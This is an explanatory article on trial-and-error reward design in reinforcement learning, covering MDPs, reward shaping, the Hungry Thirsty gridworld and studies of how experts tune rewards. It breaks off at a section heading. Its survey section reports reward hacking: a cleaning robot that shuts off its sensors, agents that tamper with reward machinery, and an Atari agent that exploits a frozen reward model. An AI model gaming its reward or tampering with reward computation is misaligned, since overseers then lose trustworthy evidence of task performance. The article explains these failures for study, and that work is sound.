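# Reward design by trial and error, and why it gives no guarantee that the trained policy does the task

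## Tasks, rewards and the open problem of designing them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to act by trying things and receiving numbers, called rewards, that grade how well it is doing. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go, drive simulated racing cars, walk in physics simulators and write code. Usually a person writes a formula for the rewards, trains the program, watches what it does, changes the formula and trains again, until the behaviour looks right. This is called trial-and-error reward design, and it produces working systems often enough to be the normal method. However, a program that behaved correctly while its designer was watching may not perform the intended task at other times.

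### States, actions and return

The learning program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. At each time step, the environment is in some *state* and the agent picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the *reward function* gives a number, the reward for that step. The agent's *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, by which it picks an action in each state. Researchers formalize this setup as a Markov decision process, or MDP, written $\langle S, A, T, \gamma, D_0, r \rangle$, where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ is the set of actions, $T$ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, $\gamma$ is a discount factor, $D_0$ gives the probability of starting in each state, and $r$ is the reward function. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current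 state and action.

One run through the environment is a *trajectory*, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, \ldots)$. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{n} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward only ten steps away counts for about 0.1%, so the agent has almost no reason to plan for it. Formally, $\gamma$ is part of the environment, but in practice the designer chooses it along with the learning algorithm's other settings.

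Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards the agent receives. The effects of summing are easy to overlook when writing down rewards one situation at a time. An agent may accept forty small penalties in a row to reach a large reward. It may also get a higher return by collecting a small reward repeatedly than by finishing the task.

### Why the reward is seldom the task itself

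The six items don't have to include what the designer wants. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) represents this separately as the *task metric* $M$, a function that takes a whole trajectory and returns a score. For a robot that has to put a cup on a shelf, $M$ might be 1 if the cup ends up there and 0 if it doesn't. The reward function instead gives a reward at each step, and the agent trains only on that reward.

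The obvious way to make the reward match the task is to give 1 on success and 0 at every other step. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook recommends something close to this, saying that the reward should convey what the designer wants achieved and leave the agent to work out how. Booth and colleagues quote this advice and point out that Sutton and Barto depart from it themselves when they give one of their example agents a bonus that grows with time to make it explore.

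A reward that is non-zero only at rare events such as success is called *sparse*. Sparse rewards can be very hard to learn from, which is a good reason to use a different reward. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely, but an untrained agent acts more or less at random. If the task is to put a cup on a shelf and no random run ends with the cup there, every run earns zero and training has no basis for favoring some actions over others.

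A sparse reward is sometimes enough. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, recalls that the reward behind DeepMind's Go program was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every move before that. Every game of Go ends, so every game produces a signal. Even this reward required a choice of rules, because human rule sets disagree in a few odd cases about who has won, and a program needs a rule that always gives an answer. OpenAI's team for the video game Dota 2 instead rewarded its agents with a weighted sum of many signals from the game. The designers chose the weights according to their opinion of what mattered and adjusted them in light of results. When the team tried rewarding only wins and losses, training ran about ten times slower and partly stalled.

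A reward that gives feedback at most steps is *dense*. The Dota reward is a typical example, as is the usual reward for teaching a simulated figure to walk. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, breaks the walking reward down into a reward for staying up, a reward for moving forward and a penalty for effort. Adding reward for such intermediate behaviour to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*. One method, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but most hand-made additions lack that property.

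So a single formula has to rank behaviours as the designer would and also lead an untrained agent towards the good ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes a trade-off between rewards that are easy to optimise but poorly aligned with what the designer meant and rewards that are well aligned but too hard to learn from. Sony's team faced this conflict with its racing agent for the game Gran Turismo, which Mathewson also discusses. The reward for progress round the track taught the agent to stay on the road and drive fast, but also to follow a quick opponent and keep making progress without risking a collision. The team wanted it to win races, so they added a reward for overtaking.

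### The design problem in symbols

If the reward need not equal the task metric, which reward should a designer pick? The natural answer is the one whose trained policy scores best on the metric:

$$r^{*}_{D} = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r,D}}\big[M(\tau)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the *learning context*, meaning the learning algorithm, its settings and the environment (or a range of these), and $\pi_{r,D}$ is the policy produced by training on $r$ in that context. The notation is from Booth and colleagues. The idea goes back to *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), which drew on evolution. Animals have built-in rewards, such as the taste of food, and natural selection favors rewards that lead animals to leave more offspring. Singh and colleagues therefore took an agent, a set of candidate reward functions, a distribution of environments and a fitness function,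 and called a reward optimal if it gives the highest expected fitness. Their fitness function corresponds to $M$, except that it scores the agent's whole life, including its poor performance early in learning.

Training searches for a policy that maximises return under $r$. This search sits inside another, in which a person or a program adjusts $r$ to maximise $M$. Trial-and-error reward design is the outer search done by hand, by a person who can try only a limited number of formulas.

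The formula scores the policy that one particular learner reaches from $r$ with the settings and training time it has, not the best possible policy under $r$. A reward could therefore score highest even if its optimal policy is terrible at the task, as long as the learner never gets close to that policy. Training with the same reward for longer, or with a better algorithm, might make the result worse.

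Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, separate the designer's interest from the agent's more explicitly. The designer has an objective reward $R_O$. The agent gets a different reward, $R(\cdot\,;\theta)$, with adjustable numbers $\theta$ in it, and the designer wants the $\theta$ that brings in the most objective reward per step over the long run:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \lim_{N \to \infty} \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_{t=0}^{N} R_O(s_t)\;\Big|\; R(\cdot\,;\theta)\Big]$$

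Sorg and colleagues explain that the designed reward may need to differ from the objective reward because agents are limited. One of their test worlds has three dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one of them, and a new worm appears in a different corridor as soon as the agent has eaten. The objective reward is 1 per worm. An agent that can plan only a couple of steps ahead often sees no worm within reach, so the objective reward gives it no basis for choosing between actions. A different reward can compensate for this limited planning. They add that the best reward for a limited agent often leads to behaviour unlike what the objective reward would produce in the long run. On this account, a designed reward partly describes the task and partly compensates for the limits of a specific learner.

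### The Hungry Thirsty gridworld

A toy problem from the 2009 paper makes these notions concrete enough to calculate with, and researchers have kept coming back to it. Booth and colleagues later asked 30 experts to design rewards for it. In their version, the agent lives for 200 steps on a 4 × 4 grid with some walls. Food sits in one randomly chosen corner and water in another. At each step the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. The rules are short:

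- The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step.
- Eating works only at the food, and only if the agent is not thirsty.
- A drink at the water removes thirst. After that, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at every step.

The state consists of the agent's location, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking does not directly add to this number, but an agent that never drinks will soon be unable to eat.

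The agent goes about ten steps on average before it becomes thirsty again. If the food is three moves from the water, the agent has roughly a 73% chance ($0.9^3$) of arriving before that happens. The right policy is to go to the water when thirsty, and otherwise to go to the food and eat until thirsty again.

All the reward functions in play depend only on hunger and thirst, so four numbers $[a, b, c, d]$ describe each of them completely. The sparse reward that matches the metric pays 1 whenever the agent is not hungry:

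| Reward function | Hungry and thirsty ($a$) | Hungry, not thirsty ($b$) | Not hungry, thirsty ($c$) | Neither ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the task metric | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best in the search by Singh and colleagues | −0.05 | −0.01 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The second row comes from an exhaustive search in which Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 settings of the four numbers on a 6 × 6 grid, with a single life of 75,000 steps. Their learner used Q-learning, which estimates the expected return from each action in each state and updates the estimate after every step. For each reward, they tried a range of learning rates and exploration rates and kept the best result.

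Many of the 3,240 rewards beat every reward that depended only on hunger. Surprisingly, even the best rewards of the form $[0, 0, x, x]$, which the agent receives only for being fed, did very badly. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because the agent's value estimates start close to zero. If each hungry step gives a small negative reward, any action the agent has tried soon looks worse than one it hasn't, so it explores. Without negative rewards, this incentive to explore is missing. Giving a reward of −0.05 for every hungry step does not change which policy is best, because it amounts to rescaling the rewards and subtracting the same constant from every step, whatever the policy. The two rewards therefore specify the same task, and any difference in results must come from how they affect learning.

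The winning reward also makes thirst slightly worse than its absence. The gap between −0.05 and −0.01 is a penalty of 0.04, and that value was the peak of a narrow range. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only one had some positive thirst penalty. Rewards that made it too pleasant not to be thirsty kept the agent near the water, where it ate too little. (That being fed and thirsty pays more than being fed and not thirsty looks odd. Singh and colleagues set those two values aside when they measured the penalty, since their agents were so rarely fed.)

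In a second experiment, the best reward differed even more from the metric. Two boxes held food, which escaped unless the agent ate on the step after opening the box. In one variant, there was no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 candidate rewards penalized a hungry step less when a box was half open. The agent therefore learned to open boxes before there was any food, and it was ready when food appeared. Under the best reward that depended only on eating, the agent had to start learning at step 10,000.

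These worlds are tiny, and the searches relied on two things that a working designer lacks: a metric that a computer could evaluate exactly for every candidate reward, and enough computing time to try them all. Still, they show that an agent can do better at a task when its reward departs from the task's own metric. This is a good reason to tinker with rewards, but it is also the source of the difficulty, because once a reward can depart from the task, a designer can no longer tell from its form whether the departure is harmless.

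### What researchers have claimed about the problem

Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most reinforcement-learning researchers never have to design a reward, because they report results on benchmarks that come with one. People who apply reinforcement learning to something new do have to design one, and a small literature has tried to explain why this is hard. Its papers are often cited together, though they make rather different claims.

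Daniel Dewey's reward engineering principle, from 2014, is that as learning systems become more general and more autonomous, designing rewards that bring about the wanted behaviour becomes both more important and more difficult. The intuition is that a stronger learner finds loopholes in its reward that a weaker one misses. If that is right, a reward's success with one agent is weak evidence that it will work with a more capable one.

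In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) identify six sources of *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. They illustrate most of them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

A cleaning robot sees the office only through its sensors, so if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can earn the same reward by shutting them off. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls this a partially observed goal. Complicated systems also contain bugs, and an agent may be able to get the reward by exploiting one. Abstract rewards, which refer to an idea rather than a measurable quantity, need a neural network to recognise the idea, and such networks make serious errors on certain inputs. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops working once it becomes a target. For example, bleach use may normally track how well a robot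 cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. Feedback loops arise when a reward reinforces itself, as when an advertising system prints popular ads in larger type, which makes them more popular. Finally, a physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough access could tamper with it.

Amodei and colleagues think bad rewards have general causes and are not just individual designers' mistakes, which would make the problem a subject for research. They write that in the relatively simple systems of 2016, developers could often correct such failures during normal iterative development, at little cost beyond some lost revenue. They expected this to get harder with more complicated rewards and agents that act over longer periods. They also warned that hacks inside a larger system often go unnoticed, which leaves designers unable to correct them. Their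 proposed remedies come with similar caveats. A cap on the total reward does not stop the robot from shutting its eyes, and combining several rewards fails when one bad behaviour scores well on all of them.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argue in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that the difficulty begins before the reward is written, because people understand what they want only implicitly and so can't write it down. They propose learning the reward instead of writing it by hand. A second network, the reward model, learns from a user's feedback what to achieve, and the agent learns separately how to achieve it. The plan assumes that a network can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it.

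They give a short proof that a correct reward exists, namely one that rewards the agent if and only if its history belongs to the set of all histories in which it behaves acceptably. The proof is sound but gives almost no help, since writing down that set is the whole problem. It also requires a reward that can depend on the agent's entire past. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, showed that some tasks cannot be captured by any reward function that depends only on the current situation, as in an MDP.

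Leike and colleagues list five challenges for their approach: the amount of feedback, situations unlike those the feedback covered, reward hacking, outcomes too bad to risk even once, and what they call the reward-result gap. They divide reward hacking into gaming, where the agent exploits an error in the reward function, and tampering, where it interferes with the machinery that computes the reward. A better reward model would in principle cure gaming, but they describe uncertainty about whether it can do so in practice as possibly the greatest weakness of the whole approach. They reproduce a case from Atari games in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model, and the reward model's scores kept rising while the actual game score collapsed.

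The reward-result gap can arise even when the reward is exactly right. The agent may explore too little, or training may stall, and the policy then behaves as though it were pursuing some other reward. They say a more capable agent is more likely to produce surprising behaviour but may also be better at avoiding unsafe states, a qualification Dewey does not make. Dewey's principle seems more reliable for loopholes, while the qualification seems more plausible for accidents.

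*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning in settings such as data centres and recommender systems. The sixth is reward functions that are unspecified, multi-objective or risk-sensitive. The reward may never have been written down, it may have to balance speed against energy use, or the worst-served customer may matter more than the average. Safety limits, for example, often go unstated because the people who run a system take them for granted. When the limits are known, designers can leave them out of the reward and look for the policy with the highest return $R(\pi)$ among those that satisfy $C^k(\pi) \leq V_k$, where each $C^k(\pi)$ is a cost and each $V_k$ is a fixed ceiling that someone still has to choose.

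Adding all the aims together is more common. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) observes that people who apply single-objective methods to a task with several aims either drop some of the aims or sum them into one number. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), the follow-up to the paper on the nine obstacles, tests such a sum. It combines the task's reward with the number of safety constraints satisfied at each step, using a single weight between 0 and 1 to balance the two. The paper recommends tracking each aim separately when evaluating the policy, because a good total can hide poor performance on one aim.

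By 2023 the reward-model approach had become standard for language models, where it is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, a second network learns to predict those judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF's difficulties into tractable ones, which better work within RLHF could overcome, and fundamental ones, which improving RLHF itself would not remove. This is a stronger claim than that of Leike and colleagues (2018), who left open whether any of their five challenges would make the approach unworkable.

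### Progress since

Researchers have formalized some of the 2016 list mathematically. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) formally defines reward hacking. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds the Goodhart effect across a wide range of environments, explains why it occurs and uses that explanation to derive new training methods. This work covers one of the six sources, Goodhart's law, fairly well, but it does little to solve the problem of the robot that shuts its eyes.

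Writing rewards now takes people less work, because language models can write reward functions as code, look at the results of training and revise the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that rewards from such systems typically far outperform those written by people. This makes it considerably easier to produce rewards that a policy can learn from, at least in simulators that can score the outcome. It is still hard to write a reward that captures the intended task. Some of the policies in that study scored well on a benchmark's own reward for walking while thrashing about instead of walking, and a scripted policy that hopped along facing backwards earned a comparable score. Only two people rated the behaviour, but the problem was easy to recognise.

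Surveys describe similar problems in everyday practice. In 2025, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* still described hand-written rewards as laborious to produce and dangerous to get wrong. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), which covers agents that write, repair and test code, names three common failures: rewards that poorly represent the real goal, rewards too sparse to learn from, and unstable ways of adding several rewards together. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues would have recognized all three in 2019. The 2026 survey also recommends that researchers report explicitly how they designed their rewards.

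## How a reward is tuned, and what the human does

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues define trial-and-error reward design as a cycle in which the designer trains a policy, watches it and revises the reward until satisfied. They add that the designer usually needs another way to compare policies, because the reward keeps changing. This can be an explicit task metric $M$ or just the designer's opinion of the runs.

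### One turn of the loop

Designers usually start with a weighted sum. They pick a few measurable features of a step, $\phi_1, \ldots, \phi_k$, and give each one a weight:

$$r(s,a,s') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, \phi_i(s,a,s')$$

Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, reproduce a highway-driving reward of this kind from 2019. The car earns $(v-40)/40$ for its speed $v$, which must lie between 40 and 80 km/h. It loses 10 for a collision, gains 0.5 for overtaking and loses 0.25 for changing lane. A person had to choose these values, which make twenty overtakes cancel out one collision.

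The designer then picks a learning algorithm and its settings, and trains the agent. This produces a learning curve, which plots return (and the task metric, if there is one) against training time. The curve shows whether the agent is still improving, has stalled or never improved. It doesn't show how the agent got its return, so the designer also watches runs. They then diagnose the problem, change a weight or a term in the reward, and train again. Sutton and Barto, in their textbook's section on designing reward signals, give three reasons to try again: the agent fails to learn, learns too slowly or learns the wrong thing.

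The situations in which the designer tests the agent can also change. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a designer who starts with a few environments and finds weights that produce good behaviour in all of them. Eventually the designer meets an environment where those weights produce bad behaviour, adds it to the set and tunes again. He and Dragan think this never ends for many systems, such as a car on real roads, which will meet layouts and traffic that its engineers did not foresee.

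### An illustration: lifting a cube

The following example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A simulated robot arm has to pick up a cube and hold it. A run lasts 200 steps, and $M$ is 1 if the arm is holding the cube at least 20 cm above the table throughout the last 40 steps, and 0 otherwise. The designer begins with

$$r = -d + h$$

where $d$ is the distance from the gripper to the cube and $h$ is the cube's height above the table, both in metres. The learning curve climbs from about −60 to nearly 0 and goes flat. On video, the gripper moves to the cube and hovers there with its fingers open. The designer infers that the agent has never discovered gripping, since closing the fingers earns nothing by itself, and adds 0.5 for every step on which both fingers press against the cube ($g = 1$):

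$$r = -d + h + 0.5\,g$$

Now the arm grips the cube but leaves it on the table. With 150 steps left in a run, this earns 75. Lifting the cube to 20 cm would earn 0.7 per step, or 105. But the half-trained arm drops the cube in about half its attempts and then earns almost nothing, so an attempt earns about 53 on average. The designer infers that, at the arm's present skill, trying to lift the cube earns less than leaving it on the table, and raises the weight on height from 1 to 10. A successful lift now earns 375, and an attempt averages about 188.

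After retraining, the return is the highest so far, but $M$ is 1 in only 3 of 20 runs. The arm hoists the cube to 80 cm, close to its full reach, and the cube slips out after about 60 steps. Each of those steps earned 8.5, for a total of 510, which beats holding the cube at 20 cm for the rest of the run. The designer infers that the reward itself is wrong, and stops paying for height above 20 cm:

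$$r = -d + 10\min(h,\,0.2) + 0.5\,g$$

The retrained arm lifts the cube to just over 20 cm and holds it there in all 20 runs, so the designer stops adjusting the reward. The first formula had already rewarded height without limit, but this did no visible harm until the agent could lift well enough to exploit it.

### The designer's jobs

The designer has to choose the reward terms, judge the behaviour, work out whether a fault comes from the reward or the learner, and decide when to stop.

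Choosing terms takes knowledge of the task. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, vehicle wear, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. If a reward includes progress but not comfort, the car may accelerate and brake violently. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) breaks the job into parts and gives it to two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. Their conversation is meant to identify objectives people may have, determine which can be measured from the available observations, and turn those into Python functions. The models also guess the likely range of each feature's total over a run, which helps in setting weights because rewards add up over the run.

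Judging behaviour is simple if a program can compute $M$. Otherwise the designer looks at runs and forms an opinion. Knox and colleagues found no formal documentation of how people do this, and report that practice varies a good deal between designers. Automatic checks help, but they can miss bad behaviour. He and Dragan used seven checks for a simulated car, including tests for collisions, leaving the track and stopping, but a car that tailgates passes all of them. They also point out that breaking such a rule can be right, as when a car brakes hard at the sight of an accident.

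When the behaviour is bad, the reward may be encouraging it, or the learner may have failed to find something better. Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the return of the observed run with that of the same run, changed as little as possible to remove the fault. If the faulty run scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. If the corrected run scores higher, it is more likely that the learner failed to find the better behaviour.

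In the cube example, hovering earned about 0 per step under the first reward, while holding the cube at 20 cm would have earned 0.2. The arm that left the cube on the table earned 0.5 per step when it could have earned 0.7. In both cases, the learner had failed to find the better behaviour. Only hoisting the cube to 80 cm earned more than doing the task. The designer nevertheless changed the reward all three times. They could have trained for longer, made the agent explore more, or started some runs with the cube already in the gripper.

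The designers in He and Dragan's study don't have this problem, because the study assumes a planner that finds the best trajectory for any given reward. Any bad behaviour must therefore come from the reward. Designers who use reinforcement learning can't be sure of that.

The procedure has no rule for when to stop. Designers stop when they are satisfied, which depends on what they happened to watch and how much time they had. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train the final agent for longer than the agents they used for tuning. If so, designers use the reward under conditions in which they never tuned it.

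### Costs, and work on physical robots

Each turn of the loop requires a new training run. Roy calls the process slow and costly for this reason, and regards it as a major obstacle to using reinforcement learning in the real world. Even on a toy problem, the Hungry Thirsty gridworld, Booth and colleagues needed between 3 and 11 minutes to train one agent with a neural network. They had tested 5,196 reward functions ten times each with a simpler learner. Doing the same with neural networks would have taken 108 to 397 days if the runs followed one another on a single machine, so they cut the list to 107, which is still far more than a person tuning by hand tests.

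A simulator puts the cube back instantly, but with a physical robot a person has to do it or build a mechanism that does. Someone must also be ready to stop the arm before it damages itself or hurts anybody. These stops affect training, because a stopped run earns no further reward. With the first cube reward, an arm far from the cube gets a small negative reward at every step, so it could raise its return by triggering an early stop, unless the designer penalizes stops.

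Stops also affect the evaluation. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report how far the cars travel per disengagement. A disengagement occurs each time the automatic mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues note that disengagements often prevent collisions. A cautious safety driver therefore lowers the distance per disengagement and raises the distance per collision, even though the policy hasn't changed.

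### How common the practice is

Sutton and Barto write that, in practice, people often design rewards by informal trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and corresponded with the researchers behind many of them. For eight papers, the researchers explained how they had arrived at their reward. In all eight cases, they had written a linear reward function and then adjusted the weights or revised the terms by hand until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy.

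These are small samples, and the two papers share several authors. Both also predate the recent use of language models to tune rewards. Still, given figures of 92% and eight out of eight, trial and error was very likely the norm. Readers would have had trouble learning this from the driving papers. Among the ten that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one thoroughly described the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions for ending a run and the length of a time step.

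### Thirty experts in a gridworld

Surveys record only what people say they do, so Booth and colleagues watched 30 people design rewards for Hungry Thirsty, the problem in which an agent must drink before it can eat. The participants came from four US research universities, and all had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth.

Each session lasted one hour. Participants worked in a programming notebook, where they chose the four numbers of the reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. They had to train at least three agents, though they could train the same one three times. They talked aloud as they worked while an experimenter took notes and occasionally asked what they were trying to do. Five minutes before the end they submitted their best combination. Everyone received \$40, and those whose agents came in the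 top ten received another \$10. The first 12 participants struggled with a 6 × 6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

The researchers then summarised every statement in the transcripts and grouped the 990 summaries into 212 narrow themes and finally 10 broad ones. They found that participants moved between several ways of working, including reasoning, testing hypotheses, intuition, random choice and folklore. One participant had heard that the scale of the reward mattered. Another argued that the scale had to be large because the agent might rarely find food.

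On average, participants tried 4.1 different reward functions, and only two stuck with a single one. Half explained at least once what they thought was wrong before they changed the reward. One realised that a heavy penalty for being hungry and thirsty also punished the agent on its way back to the water. Others chose values more casually, including a participant who had settled on values for three of the four states and said they would give the last one some arbitrary small value.

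Almost everyone (97%) shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse one. Booth and colleagues consider this compelling evidence that experts tend to shape rewards even when they don't need to. But the incentives may explain part of this result. The bonus depended on cumulative performance, which seems to favour agents that learn quickly, and many algorithms solve this problem faster with shaped rewards.

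Most participants (83%) ranked the four states by how good each one seemed and assigned rewards in that order. One participant gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 to being both. Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which collects 0.3 at nearly every step, even though each of the participant's judgements sounds sensible.

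Only 30% said anything about how rewards add up over time. One of them explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. The same person submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for that state. Just over half of the participants submitted invalid rewards, which Booth and colleagues attribute mainly to ignoring how rewards accumulate. Most of the participants who could be tested for overfitting had also overfitted their rewards.

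The study covers one toy problem, and 29 of the 30 participants were students, seven of them undergraduates. An engineer with months to spend on a robot might well reason more carefully. Participants also had to enter one number per state in the notebook, which encourages people to rank the states in a way that writing a formula from distances and speeds doesn't. In other respects their task was easier, because they knew the task metric exactly, and Booth and colleagues point out that writing one down is often hard.

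### Later evidence from practitioners

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, tested a narrower skill with 11 practitioners on the same gridworld. Participants saw two finished reward functions at a time and had to pick the one that better matched a domain expert's wishes, without training anything. They could consult the expert's ranking of 12 runs, which the researchers had generated from the task metric, and watch videos of those runs.

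Participants saw only the formulas and the ranked runs. They chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than guessing. One complained that it was very hard to look at a reward function and guess what would happen. This may explain why designers resort to training an agent and watching it, even though that is slow.

The researchers also tested an aid, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It measures how far the ranking of runs by return agrees with a person's ranking:

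$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs of runs that are in the same order in both rankings, and $Q$ is the number that are in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose a driving reward gives a successful trip a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so it ranks above staying parked. Most people would rather leave the car parked. Their ranking of these four options agrees with the reward's on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

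When participants could see this number for each reward, they chose correctly 93% of the time, and their ratings of the mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. They also took about half as long, but that difference was not statistically significant, and the measured time doesn't include the time an expert would need to rank the runs. Three participants made every choice correctly without any help. The study doesn't show whether the coefficient would help someone write a reward from scratch, which Muslimani and colleagues leave to future work.

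He and Dragan had earlier studied designers who did write rewards. They asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to tune the weights of a simplified driving reward over four rounds. Between rounds, the researchers gave the experts a new traffic situation. They picked it at random, by a simple measure of difficulty, or with an algorithm that estimated which situation would reveal most about the reward the expert intended. The algorithm's choices led to rewards that produced the fewest violations in situations held back for testing. At least in this small simulation, the situations a designer saw evidently affected the reward they ended up with.

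### Changing the problem to suit the solver

Knox and colleagues object to trial-and-error design on principle. They argue that the reward function is part of the problem, the learning algorithm is a candidate solution, and people should not alter a problem to benefit a candidate solution. If a designer edits the reward whenever the algorithm struggles, the result is a problem that this algorithm can solve, but it may no longer be the original problem.

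The penalty for collisions in a driving reward shows how this can happen. An untrained agent crashes all the time, so under a realistic penalty it may learn that staying still is safest. Lowering the penalty until the car drives solves that problem, but the penalty is then too mild once the agent drives competently. Knox and colleagues suggest instead setting the true penalty at a level that reflects acceptable risk, starting training with a smaller one, and raising it to the true value as the policy improves.

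They accept trial and error in two cases. The first is when the designer is deliberately designing a shaping reward, because shaping is part of the solution and doesn't change the problem. The second is when watching the agent changes the designer's understanding of what the task metric should be, and the designer changes the reward only to match that understanding. More generally, they advise using observed behaviour only to make the reward a better measure of the task's outcomes or to tune a separate shaping reward.

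By this standard, the cap on height in the cube example is fine because it makes the reward a better measure of the task. The bonus for gripping would also be fine if the designer had kept it in a separate shaping function. Raising the weight on height from 1 to 10 is harder to defend, since the designer did it only because this learner dropped too many cubes at that stage of training.

The objection seems to clash with Sorg and colleagues' view that a designed reward should compensate for the learner's limits. A designer can satisfy both by keeping two reward functions, one that defines the task and one that helps the learner. Booth and colleagues recommend this, and Knox suggests plotting the return from both during training so that the designer can see when gains in the shaped return no longer raise the true return. Eight of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied most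 closely used shaped rewards, and none of the eight explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward.

In his slides, Knox says that there are no best practices for designing rewards yet, and sketches a possible procedure. The designer picks the simplest set of outcomes that distinguishes degrees of success, combines them in a linear formula and adjusts the weights until the formula ranks outcomes, including gambles between them, as the designer would. The designer does not train an agent while adjusting the weights, so this step cannot fit the reward to a particular learner. Knox lists validating such practices as future work.

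## Rewards that specify the wrong task

A reward is *valid* for a task if the best possible policy under that reward is also best by the task metric, in every environment the task covers. This definition doesn't depend on training, so a valid reward can still be too sparse to learn from.

### Testing a reward without a learner

To find out whether the 30 experts in their study had written valid rewards, Booth and colleagues took the learning algorithm out of the picture. The Hungry Thirsty gridworld is small enough for this. The 4 × 4 grid has 16 squares, and the agent is either hungry or not and either thirsty or not, which makes at most 64 states. A computer that knows the rules can work out the best policy directly by *value iteration*. It gives every state a provisional value and then repeatedly replaces that value with the best the agent could expect by looking one step ahead:

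$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Once the values have almost stopped changing, the best policy is to take, in each state, the action that achieves the maximum.

For each placement of food and water, Booth and colleagues ran this procedure twice, first with the sparse reward that equals the task metric and a discount factor of 0.99, then with the expert's reward and discount factor. They then tested each policy for 100 runs and counted the steps on which the agent was not hungry. If both policies had the same average score, the expert's reward was valid for that placement. A reward that was valid for all 12 placements encoded the task.

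Comparing the policies' scores is more sensible than comparing their actions, because two policies can differ harmlessly, for example in the route they take round a wall. The test should also include the expert's discount factor, because a reward that favours the right policy at 0.99 may favour another at 0.5. The result therefore applies to the reward and discount factor together.

Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) passed with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) passed with them in opposite corners. The experts had to write a reward that worked for any placement, but their notebook drew a new placement at random each time they trained an agent. Only 4 of the 12 placements put food and water in opposite corners. If all placements were equally likely, an expert who trained just one agent on the final reward had a two-in-three chance of not testing it on any of these harder placements.

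Some invalid rewards are easy to spot. Before their large experiments, Booth and colleagues discarded every reward that gave at least as much for being hungry but not thirsty as for either of the fed states, since an agent with such a reward has no reason to leave the water. A reward that gives more for eating, but not enough to justify the walk to the food, is harder to spot.

### A reward that fails only at a distance

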